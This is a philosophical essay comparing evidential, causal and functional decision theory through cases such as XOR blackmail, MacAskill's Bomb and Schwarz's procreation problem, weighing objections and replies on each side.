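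Critics of EDT say it tells people to manage the news. Its defenders reply that an act can be bad news when other people do it, yet the agent can learn nothing from doing it herself. Suppose someone wakes up with every clock broken and wonders whether to run to work. People who run are usually late already, but most of them run because they know the time. She knows that she has no idea of the time, so she learns nothing about it from her own running, and EDT leaves her free to run.

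The XOR blackmail problem is a counterexample to this reply. Once the predictor's letter has arrived, paying the $1,000 is proof that the house has no termites, so an evidential agent pays. Yudkowsky and Soares stress that she would pay even if she knew her own motives completely, because her act reveals the state of the house rather than something about her mind. Asking what she would prefer after deciding doesn't help either, since an agent who knows that she is going to pay still prefers paying.

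Paying is still the more expensive policy, since it does nothing to prevent termites. But an evidentialist can answer with the argument from riches. Among people who have just received the letter, those who pay lose $1,000 and those who refuse lose $1,000,000. Followers of FDT do better only if the comparison begins before the letter arrives and includes everyone who never receives one. A one-boxer who compares people at the moment of choice in Newcomb's problem, but before the letter arrives in this one, needs a reason for changing the starting point. FDT provides one, because its agent chooses a response to the letter without treating its arrival as settled. But her result then illustrates the rule without independently supporting it.

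CDT also recommends refusing to pay, and does so with less theoretical machinery. CDT and FDT still disagree about what would have happened if the agent had paid. A CDT agent who has termites and refuses will say that if she had paid, she would still have received the letter and the honest predictor would have been wrong, whereas an FDT agent will say that the letter would never have come.

CDT and FDT give different answers in a slightly changed version of the story. The predictor writes to everyone once a year. She leaves the house alone if she expects the agent to pay $1,000 and infests it with termites if she expects a refusal. Causal agents still refuse, since the house is already sound or infested, and they get termites every year. Agents who follow EDT or FDT pay and keep their houses. Termites are a natural hazard in the original story but depend on the prediction in the revised one,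 and the gum problem differs from Newcomb's problem in the same way.

In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's problems, an agent can take $1 or $100. There is a tiny chance that a cosmic ray will make her do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done, in which case she needs a medical check that costs $1,000. If she is nearly certain that she will take the $1, then taking the $100 would be strong evidence that a ray had struck her, which would leave her $900 worse off, so under EDT she should take the $1. If she had started out expecting to take the $100, then under EDT she should have taken that.

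EDT allows an agent to begin by expecting to take the $1, because an agent who expects this acts on it and turns out to be right. An evidentialist may say that no rational person would begin with that expectation, but EDT doesn't exclude it. CDT and FDT recommend the $100 whatever she expects. This is good evidence that an agent should cut *some* correlations between her act and the world, but it doesn't show whether she should cut the one between her act and a prediction.

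### The bomb

FDT also has unwelcome results. In the mechanical blackmail problem, a program will publish an agent's secret unless she sends $1,000 within a day. Publication would cost her $1,000,000. It would also ruin the blackmailer, who therefore starts the program only if she predicts that the agent will pay. CDT and EDT agents pay, which makes them worth blackmailing. An FDT agent refuses. If the blackmailer wrongly expects payment 0.09 per cent of the time, agents who refuse lose $900 on average and agents who pay lose $1,000. But an FDT agent who is blackmailed by mistake knowingly loses $1,000,000 to save $1,000.

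MacAskill describes a case with a much greater loss in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. An agent, the last person in the universe, must take one of two open boxes. The right-hand box is empty, and taking it costs $100. Taking the left-hand box is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her slowly to death if she takes it. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent and put the bomb there if and only if the simulation took the right-hand box. The predictor was wrong only once in a trillion trillion cases, and left a note saying she had predicted that the agent would take the right-hand box.

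CDT and EDT tell the agent to pay the $100. MacAskill says that FDT tells her to take the bomb. If her algorithm had output "left", the simulation would have gone left too, and the left box would have held no bomb. If burning to death is as bad as losing D dollars, a policy of going left even on seeing a bomb has an expected cost of D × 10⁻²⁴ dollars, while a policy of going right costs almost exactly $100. Going left is the better policy unless D is more than 10²⁶.

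MacAskill objects that this violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which an agent who is certain what each option will lead to should choose the one she values most. Here the agent can see that taking one box will kill her and taking the other will cost her $100. The bomb is in the box even if the box would have been empty had she been a different sort of reasoner.

*Defending Functional Decision Theory* argues that the case supports FDT because, in a trillion trillion trials, followers of FDT save $100 almost every time and burn once. It also argues that the agent cannot treat the prediction as fixed, because the predictor's model of her has already made whatever decision she makes. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* defends FDT in a similar way, on the assumption that the agent and the predictor both depend on the same decision function.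 Soares and Levinstein, who published a paper on Death in Damascus in 2020, build the same assumption into the theory.

The count of trials is correct, but nobody denies that going left is the better policy to have before seeing the boxes. The agent MacAskill describes has already seen them. She is the one case in a trillion trillion, and the other people's savings don't help her. FDT also loses the advantage claimed for it over CDT in the case of exact copies. When a CDT agent imagines going left, she holds fixed the bomb she can see and supposes that the predictor made a mistake. An FDT agent holds fixed the predictor's accuracy and supposes that the bomb isn't there, which conflicts with what she sees.

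Other replies question whether she could be in this position. The predictor errs so rarely that she is far more likely to have misread the note or to be hallucinating. She may also be the simulation. Suppose the simulation sees a bomb too and feels just as real. If she goes left on seeing a bomb, the real box almost never contains one, so nearly everyone who reasons as she does and sees a bomb is simulated. Going left then loses her nothing in the real world, provided she doesn't mind what happens to a simulation. MacAskill excludes both replies by stipulating that she is certain what each act would bring about. A defender may object that no sensible person is that certain. This gives us a reason to doubt that the case could arise, but it doesn't show that she should go left if it did.

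Defenders of FDT also attack Guaranteed Payoffs itself. The principle forbids paying after a lost toss in problems like counterfactual mugging, where a predictor rewards only people who would pay if they lost. If paying is rational in such cases, the principle needs an exception. A critic of FDT can say instead that keeping one's word is valuable in itself, or that the agent should have bound herself in advance.

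*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* applies its idea of cooperating with one's past self to a version of the Bomb problem. This makes FDT's advice easier to understand, but the agent still has to decide how far back to place that past self. Just before the predictor wrote the note, she would have wanted to go left. At a still earlier time, when she had no reason to expect this predictor, she would also have had to consider imaginary predictors who reward people for avoiding bombs. FDT's defenders need to say which earlier standpoint counts, and the graph doesn't specify one.

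Some people regard the remaining dispute as one about the word "rational". Both sides agree that it is better in advance to be disposed to go left, and that going left is fatal when the bomb is there, but they would still take different boxes.

### A father's choice

Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and later published his criticisms as *On Functional Decision Theory*. In one of his cases, which *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* quotes in full, an agent wonders whether to have a child. She knows that having one would make her miserable, but she has reason to believe that her father faced exactly the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT had advised against having children, she might well not exist, and she would rather exist in misery than not at all.

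Schwarz gives no numbers, but the reasoning is easy to follow with some. Let a happy life without children be worth 100 to her, a miserable life 10 and never existing 0. Let p be the probability that she would not exist if FDT advised against having children. An FDT agent then compares

have a child: 10

do not: 100 × (1 − p)

and has the child if p is above 0.9. A CDT or EDT agent with the same father already knows that she exists. She has no child and gets 100. FDT's followers therefore do worse than their rivals, although everyone in the story receives only the natural results of what people decide.

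Defenders answer that the case is unfair because every agent's father follows FDT, so even a CDT agent's existence depends on what FDT recommends. In a fairer version, each agent's father followed the same theory as the agent, and CDT fathers would usually have had no children. If p is 0.95, a CDT agent's prospects before anyone has decided are worth 5 and an FDT agent's are worth 10. A commenter on *A Reaction to Wolfgang Schwarz's "On Functional Decision Theory"* likewise says that a simple calculation of expected value favours having the child.

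The change helps less than it seems to. In Schwarz's original case, the father's decision depends only on what FDT recommends, just as the forecast of Newcomb's predictor depends on what the agent decides. If the case is unfair because it singles out FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares need a general definition of fairness, which they don't have. And in the revised case, the few causal agents who exist still live happily without children. If p is 1, no causal agents exist, and anyone deciding whether to have a child can infer from her own existence that she will. FDT then does better only if people who never exist count as losers, and whether an agent should care about them depends on what she values, not on how she models her decision.
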